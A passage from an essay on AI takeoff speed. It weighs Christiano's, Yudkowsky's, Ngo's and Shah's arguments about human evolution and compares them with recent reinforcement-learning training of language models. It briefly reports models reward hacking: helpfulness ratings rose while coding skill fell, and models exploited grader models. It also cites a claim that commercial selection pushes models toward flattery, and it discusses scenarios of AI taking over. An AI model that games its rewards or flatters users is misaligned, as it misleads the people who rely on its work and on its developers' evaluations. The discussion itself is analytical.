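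In Boyd and Richerson's model, the answer to Shah's question about the monkey depends on how much of a burden its mental equipment is. With the numbers used earlier, the monkey would have slightly more children if that burden were less than 4.7% of the skill's value, and fewer if it were more. I think Shah is right that natural selection can respond only to this difference. But Ngo also wanted to know what would happen if something *did* select for culture, and Shah's point doesn't settle that.

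One way to approach this is Ngo's thought experiment about breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. The breeders could take the monkeys across the adaptive valley by keeping the best copiers, even if those monkeys would have left fewer young in the wild. The three explanations predict different results after that.

If culture came late only because natural selection had not favored it, the monkeys' copying and tools should both improve from the start. If culture depends on other abilities, copying might improve early while the tools hardly change until memory and reasoning improve too. If culture is too complex, even copying should barely improve until the breeders have changed many other traits. In the comments, Ngo explained that a change to an animal is "simple" if perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early culture could produce it, which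 is much less time than has passed since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

Under the copying arithmetic, the same breeding programme could fit either side's prediction. Suppose the monkeys initially get 20% of steps wrong, the breeders halve this error rate every 50 generations, and each skilled monkey has 1.1 learners on average. One-step skills begin to last at about generation 60, ten-step skills at 220 and fifty-step skills at 340. If skills of every length are useful, the monkeys' abilities grow throughout, as Shah expects. If almost everything that leads to civilization takes fifty steps, the breeders see little progress for more than 300 generations and then a lot, which is closer to what Ngo expects.

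Ngo chose monkeys for this experiment because chimpanzees' general abilities might already be good enough for culture to cause a leap, however carefully anyone bred them. But a leap in chimpanzees wouldn't show that culture has to arrive suddenly. Their other abilities would have built up over millions of years without selection for culture, and breeders who started earlier could have developed culture and those abilities together.

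## Does the human case still show that a small change can bring broad ability?

If natural selection neglected science and culture until late, as Christiano says, then we can learn little from the human leap about how steadily those abilities grow when somebody is trying to improve them. But Yudkowsky argues in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that we can still learn something about minds from the fact that the leap happened.

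He starts by saying that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building the first nuclear plant requires mastering nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and the handling of heat. No animal's ancestors relied on any of these to survive, so natural selection could not have built a separate skill for each. It shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and those brains turned out to be able to master these fields too.

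Natural selection also works by adding genes, "and not too many of them". Chimpanzee genes were selected only for how well they served chimpanzee life, yet adding a modest number of genes to a chimpanzee-like animal produced a creature that could learn almost anything. Yudkowsky concludes that for some possible designs of a mind, a small change brings "a lump of capability". That would be true whether or not natural selection was aiming at intelligence, and AI researchers may come upon such a change too.

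In a later conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger made a similar point about algorithms. He said it is a fact about the physical world whether some method unlike current ones could match human scientists without enormous computing power. So he was confused about why people who expect gradual progress put so much weight on the observation that most innovations have little impact.

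Yudkowsky replied that he had already granted that generality should develop along a somewhat different curve when people aim for it. He thought gradient descent showed one way this could happen, because it memorizes shallow patterns much faster than evolution lays down genes. GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator from 2020, and MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, therefore each covered a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution. Yudkowsky allowed that people might build other things before anything as deeply general as a human, but he wrote that "humans don't get any less possible."

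We know such designs exist because humans are examples. It's much less clear that AI researchers will reach one by a small step, or that they will do so before lesser systems have changed the economy. This depends partly on how small our ancestors' step was.

### How small was the step?

The human line separated from the chimpanzee line only about 6 million years ago, but the number of neurons in the human brain has roughly tripled since then. If the increase in size was what mattered, the counterpart in AI is a bigger computer, which developers can see coming. If the key was instead a new way of wiring the brain, a new idea could produce a similar jump in AI without any visible increase in spending.

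Nobody in the exchange counts the genes involved. Yudkowsky's arithmetic from 2013 gives some reason to think they were few, because a new mutation usually disappears and takes a long time to spread if it doesn't. But selection can also make many existing variants slightly more or less common, and the guppy breeders didn't have to wait for new mutations. So the short time since the split limits how much selection our ancestors can have undergone, but we can't infer from it how many genes took part.

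Genes were also only part of what made humans so broadly capable. People with modern brains lived for a very long time without metallurgy, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that humans needed some further mental techniques, such as written language and science, that required no new brain machinery. Ngo once found it fairly compelling that AI would take off because humans had, but says in a conversation with Yudkowsky that looking into the details changed this. Ngo argues that the human takeoff came partly from a sharp cultural shift that won't occur when people train AIs. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* goes further and argues that individual brains improved continuously until culture removed a bottleneck in passing knowledge on.

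Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that AI will have advantages that humans lack. Nobody can enlarge a human brain or merge it with others, but people may be able to run more and more of an AI. He compared this to communication between humans, "but squared".

Culture can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn metallurgy from them, so something about human brains must let us learn from a culture. Starting a new field seems to take more ability than learning an existing one. Yudkowsky suggests that if only the least intelligent tenth of humanity had ever lived, they might have taken a very long time to invent science, or never invented it. Humans began doing science only recently, when a few unusually able people could barely manage it.

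This makes the human case weaker evidence for a *sudden* gain in broad ability. The change in our ancestors' brains seems to have let people learn many unrelated fields from one another, but people could rarely start a new field themselves. Most of the breadth then came from thousands of years of accumulated work. An AI that could read everything people had written would get much of that work at once, so its abilities could grow faster than ours did. That speed would come from the written work as well as from the AI's design.

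### One ingredient or many?

Rohin Shah tried to state the underlying disagreement in the conversation between Shulman and Yudkowsky. By Shah's account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that one thing, which we might call general cognition, drives a mind's impact on the world. On this view, it is either absent or at least at human level, and rats, dogs and chimpanzees don't have it, though they can be impressive in other ways.

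Christiano believes there is no such driver, or that it appears well before human level. In his view, heuristics, or rules of thumb, just become increasingly general and have correspondingly more impact. Shah adds that on this view human evolution went unusually fast because the more general heuristics hadn't been very useful to animals. Christiano can therefore use the argument about changing selection pressures to reconcile a gradual picture of intelligence with the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

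Shah thought this disagreement would be almost impossible to bet on. If both sides expect much the same things until the time Yudkowsky expects general cognition to appear, they can't settle a bet before then.

Yudkowsky's description is slightly less abrupt than Shah's. In a further conversation with Christiano, published in 2022, he says that general intelligence starts working when enough pieces come together. He pictures somebody adding a gear to a machine and things beginning to happen, perhaps slowly enough at first that people still have to push. Later the machine's progress builds on itself. He contrasts this with turning up a dial by 50% and getting results 50% faster.

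He also roughly lists what chimpanzees already have: perception with some control over imagination, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for practised skills. He suggests that adding some reflection to these would produce a human. He offers this as an illustration, not as a finding about brains.

Yudkowsky placed an important improvement in the brain's algorithms somewhere between the dinosaurs and some primate or bird, rather than a giant one between chimpanzees and humans. He thought this earlier improvement had allowed later brains to gain more from growing. A large dinosaur could have spared the energy for a big brain more easily than a small ape could, so on this view something other than size must have held dinosaurs back. When Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, learned where he placed the improvement, she asked why the decisive one for AI should still lie in the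 future.

Shulman had mentioned some complications. If dinosaurs were cold-blooded, which experts dispute, they used only about a tenth as much energy as a mammal of the same size. And the improvement that primates and birds share may be in hardware, since both fit unusually many neurons into a given mass of brain.

If the key step in evolution came long before there were apes, Cotra asked, why couldn't the matching step in AI be the invention of neural networks, which she dated to the 1960s, or backpropagation in the 1980s? Backpropagation is the method for working out how each setting in a network contributes to its errors. Forecasters could then extrapolate from the progress made since. Their trends would already include improvements such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, so only a much bigger improvement would break the trend.

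Yudkowsky's next messages dealt with other questions Cotra had asked, but the human case still leaves him an answer. Even if the key discovery came early, enlarging the brain from monkey to chimpanzee had ordinary results, while enlarging it again from chimpanzee to human led to spaceships. So an early discovery doesn't rule out a late jump, but the warning sign would be measurable growth in existing AI systems rather than an unforeseen idea from a small laboratory.

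### What would the curve look like?

Yudkowsky accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance and describes what would answer the charge. Christiano would have to describe the curves that combined to produce the human leap while evolution was rewarding other things, then rearrange them for the case of people building AI and show that the result is smooth. Yudkowsky wonders whether this demands too much rigour, but says he made this kind of argument himself in 2013.

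Without such a curve, Yudkowsky thinks Christiano is asking for "a specific miracle", in which AI passes through systems general enough to double the world economy over four years and nobody finds a more general design during those years. He imagines an opposite essay that assumes a fast takeoff and then shows that each argument for a slow one might fail. That essay could convince readers just as well without informing them any better.

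The Lande equation describes how one trait changes over time when selection pressure changes, but Yudkowsky's claim is about breadth of ability. A toy model shows what his claim requires. Suppose a fully general mind has 20 parts, and each field of knowledge needs a random subset of them. A mind with 19 of the parts can work in any field that doesn't need the missing part.

| Parts that each field needs | Fields open to a mind with 19 of the 20 parts |
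|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 20 | none |

Yudkowsky roughly estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology and less than 10% of human impact. If impact means the share of fields that are open to them, his figures hold only if almost every field needs almost every part of that technology.

But large projects need several fields at once. A nuclear plant needs at least the four that Yudkowsky lists. If half of all fields are open and we treat them as independent, only 1 in 16 four-field projects is possible. Adding the last part doubles the number of open fields but multiplies the number of possible four-field projects by 16. So Yudkowsky can explain a large jump in impact with a much smaller gain in breadth.

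Ngo expects fewer thresholds in AI's impact mainly because humans will fill in whatever AIs can't do, which fits this model well. An AI that can handle two of the four fields can work with people who handle the other two, and together they can still build the plant. Our ancestors had no such partners. Ngo claims that humans would have developed more gradually if they could have learned culture from another intelligent species.

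Yudkowsky partly agreed, and said he expected little effect on world output before AI could bypass the human economy entirely, for a similar reason. Until then, he expected people to build industries that are mostly human with one thing added by AI, take the profits and go no further. In the toy model, human partners make the rise more gradual for as long as the AI needs them, but a sudden change can still come when it gets the last part and can work without them at its own speed.

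Yudkowsky also draws a more general lesson from human history, which is that we should expect "some weird thresholds" in the history of AI too. Human history contained a threshold, perhaps in communication or culture, and he thinks it would be a mistake to treat this as a peculiarity of our species. In his view, we imagine that AI will have a simple history because we don't know that history yet.

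This is reasonable, but we can't infer from one case how many thresholds to expect or how much they will matter. Many could matter as little as the step from monkey to chimpanzee. And although Yudkowsky asks Christiano for a curve, his own picture of the added gear doesn't include one for AI. It doesn't specify how much ability a system would have just before the gear was added, or how long people would have to keep working on the system afterwards.

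### How much can the selection story explain away?

Christiano admits that the gap between chimpanzees and humans looks strange compared with the normal pattern of human technology. He finds it much simpler to explain the gap by supposing that evolution and engineers optimize for different things than by supposing that intelligence is unlike other technologies.

His Bayesian limit measures how far this explanation can protect a belief in smooth progress. Suppose intelligence has no threshold that would cause a leap anyway. Then *p* is again the probability that natural selection neglected the relevant abilities, and *q* is the probability that such neglect would end in a leap like ours. Seeing the leap can multiply the odds of a threshold by at most 1/(*pq*). If *p* is one half and *q* is close to 1, someone who initially gave a threshold a 20% chance can raise that to at most about 33%.

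*p* has to be the value a fair judge would have given before knowing that the story was needed. Yudkowsky doubts that it would have been high. He complains that theories which "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often don't have very good prior probabilities. His examples of sudden progress, besides humans and chimpanzees, include fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player.

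The worry about excuses grows with the number of awkward cases. Suppose each case needs its own explanation, and each explanation independently has a probability of one half. With two cases, the evidence can multiply the odds by 4, raising a 20% starting probability to 50%. With three, it can raise that probability to 67%. Christiano can reply that the many smooth records in the history of technology, which Yudkowsky's list leaves out, are evidence for the opposite view.

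The story about natural selection also draws on biology developed independently of the AI debate. Boyd and Richerson worked out why culture is hard to start in 1996, more than 20 years before Christiano wrote about takeoff, and they were trying to explain animal behaviour. Christiano's premise that selection cannot look ahead is standard biology. This independent support favours a fairly high *p*, but it doesn't establish whether the neglect was strong enough to account for the whole leap.

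Yudkowsky's point about breadth affects *q*. If natural selection had neglected one skill, that skill might later improve suddenly, but this wouldn't explain why people also became able to do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Suppose *p* is one half, but neglect would produce a leap as *broad* as ours only one time in five. The limit is then 10, and the 20% can rise to 71% after all. Someone who thinks the breadth came mainly from culture can set *q* much higher, because learning from others helps in every field.

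Christiano's limit also applies only to whether an ability improves suddenly when people are aiming at it. It doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's claim that broadly capable designs exist close to an ape's. The single example of humans is enough to prove that, however natural selection produced them.

Both men set aside parts of the human case when they think the circumstances differ. Yudkowsky says he writes off the way humans developed morality, because he doesn't think human niceness is a reason to expect niceness from AI. Christiano agrees that one species winning everything looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own, but he discounts this because companies can raise huge sums and combine their efforts, and evolution has no equivalent. The dispute is therefore over whether their reasons for setting these parts aside are good.

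### The investor who preferred cheetahs

In the 2022 transcript, Yudkowsky tries out a different defence of the comparison. People might think that early humans went unnoticed only because natural selection has no foresight and one species can't copy another's successes. Human investors could look ahead and copy what worked, so perhaps with investors in charge many species would have raced to develop intelligence.

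To test this, Yudkowsky imagines the owner of a company called Cheetahs Inc., who wants faster cheetahs and may borrow ideas from any animal. The owner would envy falcons and ignore humans. Yudkowsky uses *G* for whatever human brains produce that can be turned into other things. A small amount of G doesn't make anyone fast. Even a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest creatures, and a sensible investor would have kept spending on muscles and tendons. By the time humans had enough G to build a car, they had practically won.

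AI companies could make the same choice by investing mostly in specialized robots and little in a more general line of research, because its early systems made poor robots. That research could then improve suddenly without the heavy investment and close competition that Christiano expects to keep progress smooth.

Christiano objected that the example picks the wrong use for G. Humans are great at breeding animals and were doing it thousands of years before they built cars, so Cheetahs Inc. could have profited from hiring humans long before any human invention could outrun a cheetah. Christiano wanted an explanation of why the owner wouldn't use G to improve the breeding.

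Yudkowsky then described two series, human ancestors from H(1) to H(n) and general AI systems from AGI(1) to AGI(n). The last human in the series builds cars and takes over the world, and the last AI builds profitable robots and takes over the world. He said that if AI copied the human pattern exactly, it would become able to build more profitable robots about an hour before it could take over. This wasn't his median estimate, but he pointed out that something like it had already happened once.

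Christiano thinks the important moment comes when AI can replace the people who *design* robots, rather than when it becomes a good robot itself. That could happen an hour or two years before the end of the series. We can't learn which from evolution, because no early human took over from natural selection in designing the next one. He expects general AI to be mediocre before it is great, and the mediocre version to be "spectacularly valuable for accelerating R&D", so it would attract enormous investment even if it were a clumsy robot. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace the designers, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

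In the 2021 exchange, too, Yudkowsky used human history to argue for a short interval. He wrote that over the last 10,000 years, humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI. Scaled from evolutionary time to AI development, he put this at about a month. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 10,000 years is about one six-hundredth of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and the same fraction of the 70 years since AI research began is about six weeks.

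But there is no good reason to convert the times in this way. Culture moved much faster than evolution because people can pass on an idea in an afternoon, while passing on genes takes a generation. Human researchers already work at the speed of culture, so an AI that replaces them won't automatically gain the same advantage. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, just as culture overtook evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in our ancestors' history intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and Christiano didn't give a date.

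They also disagreed about whether small amounts of G had been much use to our ancestors. Yudkowsky said Christiano's view would require humans to have been great at various things, and very profitable, long before agriculture. Christiano thought they had been, and said human brains are better than other animals' at nearly everything, including controlling a body. He expected a human brain adapted to an elephant's body to beat ordinary elephants without using tools. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered whether it was central to their disagreement. Christiano admitted that he knew little about how animals control their movements and might change his mind.

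Nobody can try the elephant experiment, but the brain's energy needs offer some evidence. Each enlargement of our ancestors' brains used extra energy, so it must have brought in roughly enough extra food to supply it. The slow average growth of those brains suggests that the surplus was small. An investor looking at *Homo erectus* would have seen a business that covered its costs, which is a better return than Yudkowsky's example suggests but hardly enough to attract a rush of investment.

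Early AI systems could be far more profitable than that, because they don't have to live by hunting and gathering. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would move closer to the opposite view only if he believed that general AI develops on a separate branch of technology from the AI people already pay for. He would also have to believe that this branch is very close to explosive self-improvement, or that people will keep neglecting it until it gets there.

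## Do AI developers aim at capability in the way the argument needs?

The selection pressures on our ancestors changed, but Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, says that "nothing analogous will happen for AI projects". He means the research field as a whole, not each training run.

AI developers select systems at two levels. During a training run, an algorithm adjusts a network's settings to improve some number, such as the training loss. Between runs, people compare finished systems, decide which ones to sell and choose what the next run will reward. Suppose a company trains one model on legal documents and another on computer code, and customers pay far more for the coding model. Neither run contained any information about customers, but the company will probably use more code next time. Christiano's premise is about decisions between runs, so it could be true even if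 no training run has rewarded usefulness directly.

### What a training run rewards

The training of a language model such as GPT-3 begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If the model gives a probability *p* to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is −ln(*p*). A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. Pretraining reduces the average loss over all the text.

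An ability can be very valuable to people but hardly affect a model's average loss in pretraining. Suppose that skill at long calculations raises the probability the model gives to the right word from 10% to 90%, but matters for only one word in 100,000. The skill then lowers the average loss by about 0.00002. Raising the probability of every right word from 25% to 25.5% lowers it by 0.02, about 900 times as much. Pretraining therefore rewards the skill so weakly that it is nearly a by-product. Pretraining also rewards imitating people's mistakes, because a model that gives high probability only to correct sums will predict a page of bad arithmetic poorly.

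Developers then usually train the model further, which they call *post-training*. One method is to reward answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting people's choices, and developers train the first model to get higher scores. Sometimes an AI makes the comparisons instead. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes building 66,000 such pairs by using one of its own models to judge each pair four times.

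A model can get higher ratings without doing better work. When DeepSeek trained a model on these helpfulness scores, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. This is called *reward hacking*, and DeepSeek limited it by using the ratings only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

Another method rewards answers that a computer can check. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. (Training on ratings usually does too.) DeepSeek used this method to produce R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them for a correct result and for a required format. An answer's effect on training depended on its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If format is ignored and 4 of the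 16 answers are correct, each correct one counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while one that solves it once in 10 tries has a chance of over 80%. A skill can therefore go almost unrewarded while it is rare, then improve quickly once it is a little more common.

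Something like this happened during R1-Zero's training. Early on, the model almost never used the word "wait" when reconsidering an answer. It did so occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000. The researchers may have contributed to the later rise by doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when accuracy and answer length both jumped. Either way, the pattern fits Christiano's concession about single training runs.

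A check of the final answer is harder to fool than a rating, but it covers only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable or solve a slightly different problem from the one the customer had in mind.

### What people reward between runs

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tools company Cursor, says scores on public benchmarks often match real-world usefulness only loosely. On one popular test of software repair, two models of quite different ability, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, scored 73.3% and 74.9%. The typical task on such tests required changing 7 to 10 lines of code and came with a long, precise description. Cursor built its own test from its engineers' real requests, where the typical task required changing 181 lines and the description was much shorter.

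Cursor also watched for habits that users wouldn't like and sometimes changed the training target by adding rewards to correct them. For example, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in its code comments. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and penalized the model for leaving its to-do lists unfinished.

This is good evidence for Christiano's premise. No single score captured usefulness, but people who cared about usefulness noticed when the scores diverged from it and kept adjusting them, which nobody does in natural selection. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates that companies spend most of their R&D computing budget on work other than the final run, which gives them many chances to make such adjustments.

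But companies don't select purely for ability either. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the process that shapes language models "commercial evolution". Companies show different versions of a model to large groups of users and increasingly favour versions that bring more people back each day. Karpathy thinks this encourages flattery. A company could make its model more popular this way for years without making it any better at science.

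Karpathy adds that an animal may die if it fails at one task, while a language model can fail to count the letters in "strawberry" and stay in use. Commercial selection therefore allows gaps in ability. If a product sells well without some ability, its makers may have little reason to add it soon, even if the ability would later be very valuable.

### What researchers can overlook

Even people who care only about usefulness can choose only among the systems that somebody builds. Ngo mainly worries that researchers will spend a long time missing some simple way to make AI much more useful, either because nobody thinks of it or because the academic mainstream dismisses it. Ngo's example is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, after which the field dismissed their potential. It is hard to know how much this slowed progress, because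 the computers of the time could have trained only very small networks.

Ngo also suspects that we wouldn't have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees if we had never seen an example. AI researchers do have humans as an example, but Ngo points out that people have still made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works, so they could easily miss something important.

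Christiano could answer that jumps are rare in other technologies, although researchers in those fields must have overlooked big ideas too. Ngo thinks AI is different because the training algorithm does most of the designing. An engineer who designs a bridge knows what each beam is for. People who train a network don't know what most of its settings do, or what the algorithm is doing when it changes them, so their intuitions are a poor guide to which big changes would help. (Ngo also thinks growing computing power could make a late insight more powerful.)

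Developers' reports support Ngo on this point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls the methods for scaling up reinforcement learning "more art than science". *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published language model, explains that the theory of reinforcement learning is less developed than that of pretraining, so the team had to run each stage of post-training several times to find settings that worked.

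Developers can sometimes predict a method's results even when they understand it poorly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and presents a training recipe whose final performance researchers could predict from the early part of a run. Such predictions help developers avoid surprises from a method they already use, but don't help them find one they have overlooked.

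Ngo's remaining objection is that developers may know what abilities they want but be unable to specify them to the training algorithm. Ngo calls this *capabilities misspecification*. Good feedback may be too hard to provide, or a suitable training environment too hard to build. Developers might then train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. The skills that matter most would then be by-products, much as science was in human evolution, and could improve just as unevenly.

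Ngo accepts Christiano's claim that this hadn't yet affected the field as a whole. But the same was true of systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, and many people expect that problem to get worse as AI becomes more general. The comparison is imperfect, because a missing ability is usually easier to notice than a hidden goal. Cursor could see that its model wrote bad comments, for example. But it is harder to notice that a model is bad at something like choosing research topics, and harder still to reward it for choosing better ones.

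### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah replied to Ngo that even clumsy optimizers make steady progress if they keep judging AI systems by their usefulness. He also found it odd to expect more jumps from less capable researchers, since fundamental discoveries, such as those behind nuclear weapons, come from deep understanding.

Ngo agreed that some kinds of incompetence make jumps less likely, because people who can't make breakthroughs won't make sudden ones. He saw the danger in people who are clever enough to find a simple, powerful change but spend a long time looking in the wrong place. Shah replied that he would find this worry more convincing if Ngo could show that people are not selecting for intelligence.

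In terms of the Lande equation, Shah says that people will keep β, the selection pressure, high for useful abilities. Ngo's worry about overlooked ideas is mostly about G, the variation available to selection. If every laboratory builds nearly the same kind of system, customers have little to choose between, however much they would pay for something better. If a newly published method raises G fortyfold, progress becomes forty times faster without any change in what people want.

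Research differs from breeding in that people can deliberately create the variation they need. But the equation shows why a steady target doesn't guarantee steady progress. Shah's condition rules out only the cause of jumps that Christiano finds in human evolution, so Ngo can accept this and still expect jumps from late discoveries.

### The turn to reasoning

Developers have greatly changed how they train language models since 2024, so we can check whether they behaved as Christiano expected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of bigger pretraining. Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pretraining a millionfold. Developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models.

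According to *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), early work on language models used reinforcement learning mainly to align answers with human values, through models of people's preferences. More recent work has used it to strengthen reasoning, with rules that compare the model's output with a reference answer. So the target of this part of training changed from answers people preferred to correct answers.

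DeepSeek's reports show post-training growing relative to pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 processor hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model and used 147,000 hours for the additional training, including R1-Zero. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining.

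| Model | Report published | Post-training as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% |

The share rose more than fiftyfold in a year, although pretraining still took most of the computing power. *Olmo 3* also reports that pretraining used most of the processor hours, while post-training took about nine days. These are models whose makers publish their figures. Epoch AI warns in an essay that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, so training hours may understate the change.

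Other companies made the same shift. The programmer Simon Willison says in a review of 2025 that every notable AI laboratory released at least one reasoning model that year. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for reinforcement learning. The data supplier Scale AI says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz 2026) that it now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

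The abilities that training now rewarded improved greatly. R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a run that used less than 4% as much processor time as pretraining. By the end, its answers also contained five to seven times as many words such as "mistake" and "verify" as at the start, though nobody had taught it to check its work. DeepSeek's comparison of the finished V3 and R1 models shows which abilities improved.

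| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Following instructions about format (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

Scores doubled or nearly doubled on the kinds of tasks where answers were checked during training, and changed much less on others. DeepSeek had used very little reinforcement learning data for software engineering, and expected its models to get better at it once it had more. We would expect this pattern if a change of target had caused the improvement.

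### Was it like the change in human evolution?

So the target changed within training, and the change spread across the industry in about a year. This seems to go beyond what Christiano conceded about single runs. But his premise is about what the field was aiming at, and developers had wanted better reasoning for years before they began rewarding it this way. For instance, they had found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers. V3 already scored 39% on the same mathematics competition, against 9% for a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. By contrast, in human evolution as Christiano describes it, nothing had been selecting for science beforehand.

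The reason for the turn to reinforcement learning also fits Christiano's view of developers, because they were looking for whatever made their systems better and moved their money when they found it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there has been markedly little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4. OpenAI did train GPT-4.5 with ten times more pretraining compute, but then quietly retired it. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says reinforcement learning offered so much capability per dollar that it took over computing power meant for pretraining.

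Karpathy's explanation also raises a problem for Christiano, though. If developers had already divided their budgets well, an extra dollar would have produced about the same benefit wherever they spent it. Reinforcement learning could offer so much more per dollar only if they had been using too little of it. Karpathy says that the laboratories spent 2025 "chewing through the overhang" of this new stage. So developers had left a large and fairly simple improvement unused, which Christiano's argument says they should rarely do.

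How badly this damages the argument depends on how long the improvement had been available. A model that almost never finds a correct answer gets almost no reward, so reinforcement learning may have been a poor use of computing power until pretraining was good enough. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and found that those with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. For one small model, the best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

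Cursor found something similar with code. It gave three versions of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining, and the versions that then predicted code better earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. If this holds for the largest models, developers' late start on reinforcement learning would have been at least partly good timing, because a developer aiming at usefulness all along would also have started with very little and added more later.

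OpenAI's delay seems to have been short. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 and a preview of o1 that September, so if SemiAnalysis is right that the two share a base model, that model went only a few months without reasoning training. Older models might have benefited from it too. The cleanest test would be to give pretrained models from 2022 and 2023 reasoning training, using no more computing power than developers could have afforded then. Large gains would mean that the field had neglected the method for years, which would make the comparison with human evolution much stronger, while small gains would mean that developers adopted it about when it became worthwhile.

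Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had learned only from single-step tasks gained essentially no ability to solve two-step tasks through reinforcement learning. When the model had first seen some two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised its chance of solving a two-step task within 64 attempts by about 2 percentage points. The advantage disappeared at 512 attempts, which means the training had only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

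Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. Cursor found that training improved both its model's average answer and the best of several answers, which suggests that the training did more than make the model reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

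If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, the recent improvement in reasoning resembles the guppy experiments, in which breeders quickly produced larger brains from existing genetic variation. Pretraining would have built up the ability to reason as a by-product, and rewarding correct answers would have made it usable. The jump would then look much larger if we scored only a model's first answer than if we counted a success in any of hundreds of attempts. Customers mostly care about the first answer, so usefulness could jump even if models gained little new ability.

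Developers have since extended the same kind of reward to more of what customers want. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks in which the model had to use tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own criteria for success, and then training a single model to imitate them all. Developers are less likely to neglect an ability for long if they keep finding gaps and building rewards to fill them.

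The remaining gaps are mostly in work that is hard to check. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* used another model to grade answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek had already seen how a model in training can exploit another model's judgments. The ability to judge which scientific questions are worth asking may therefore still develop largely as a by-product of training on other things. Developers have wanted this ability all along, but it could still improve as abruptly as competition mathematics did if somebody found a reliable way to reward it.

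## Has AI progress been smooth on what developers aim at?

Christiano's argument predicts steady improvement on whatever people reward but allows sudden improvement in everything else. We can check both claims against the records of older technologies and of AI.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts had verified only about five large jumps when it wrote about human evolution in 2018. By 2020 it had examined 37 technological trends, measuring each advance by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier trend's rate. Ten events represented more than a century of progress on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than its predecessors. Dozens of other jumps were smaller or less certain.

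Ten in 37 is probably too high a rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends where someone suspected a jump. The list still counts against the claim that whatever people pursue improves gradually. For example, people had wanted faster news from across the ocean long before the first transatlantic telegraph cable provided it in 1858.

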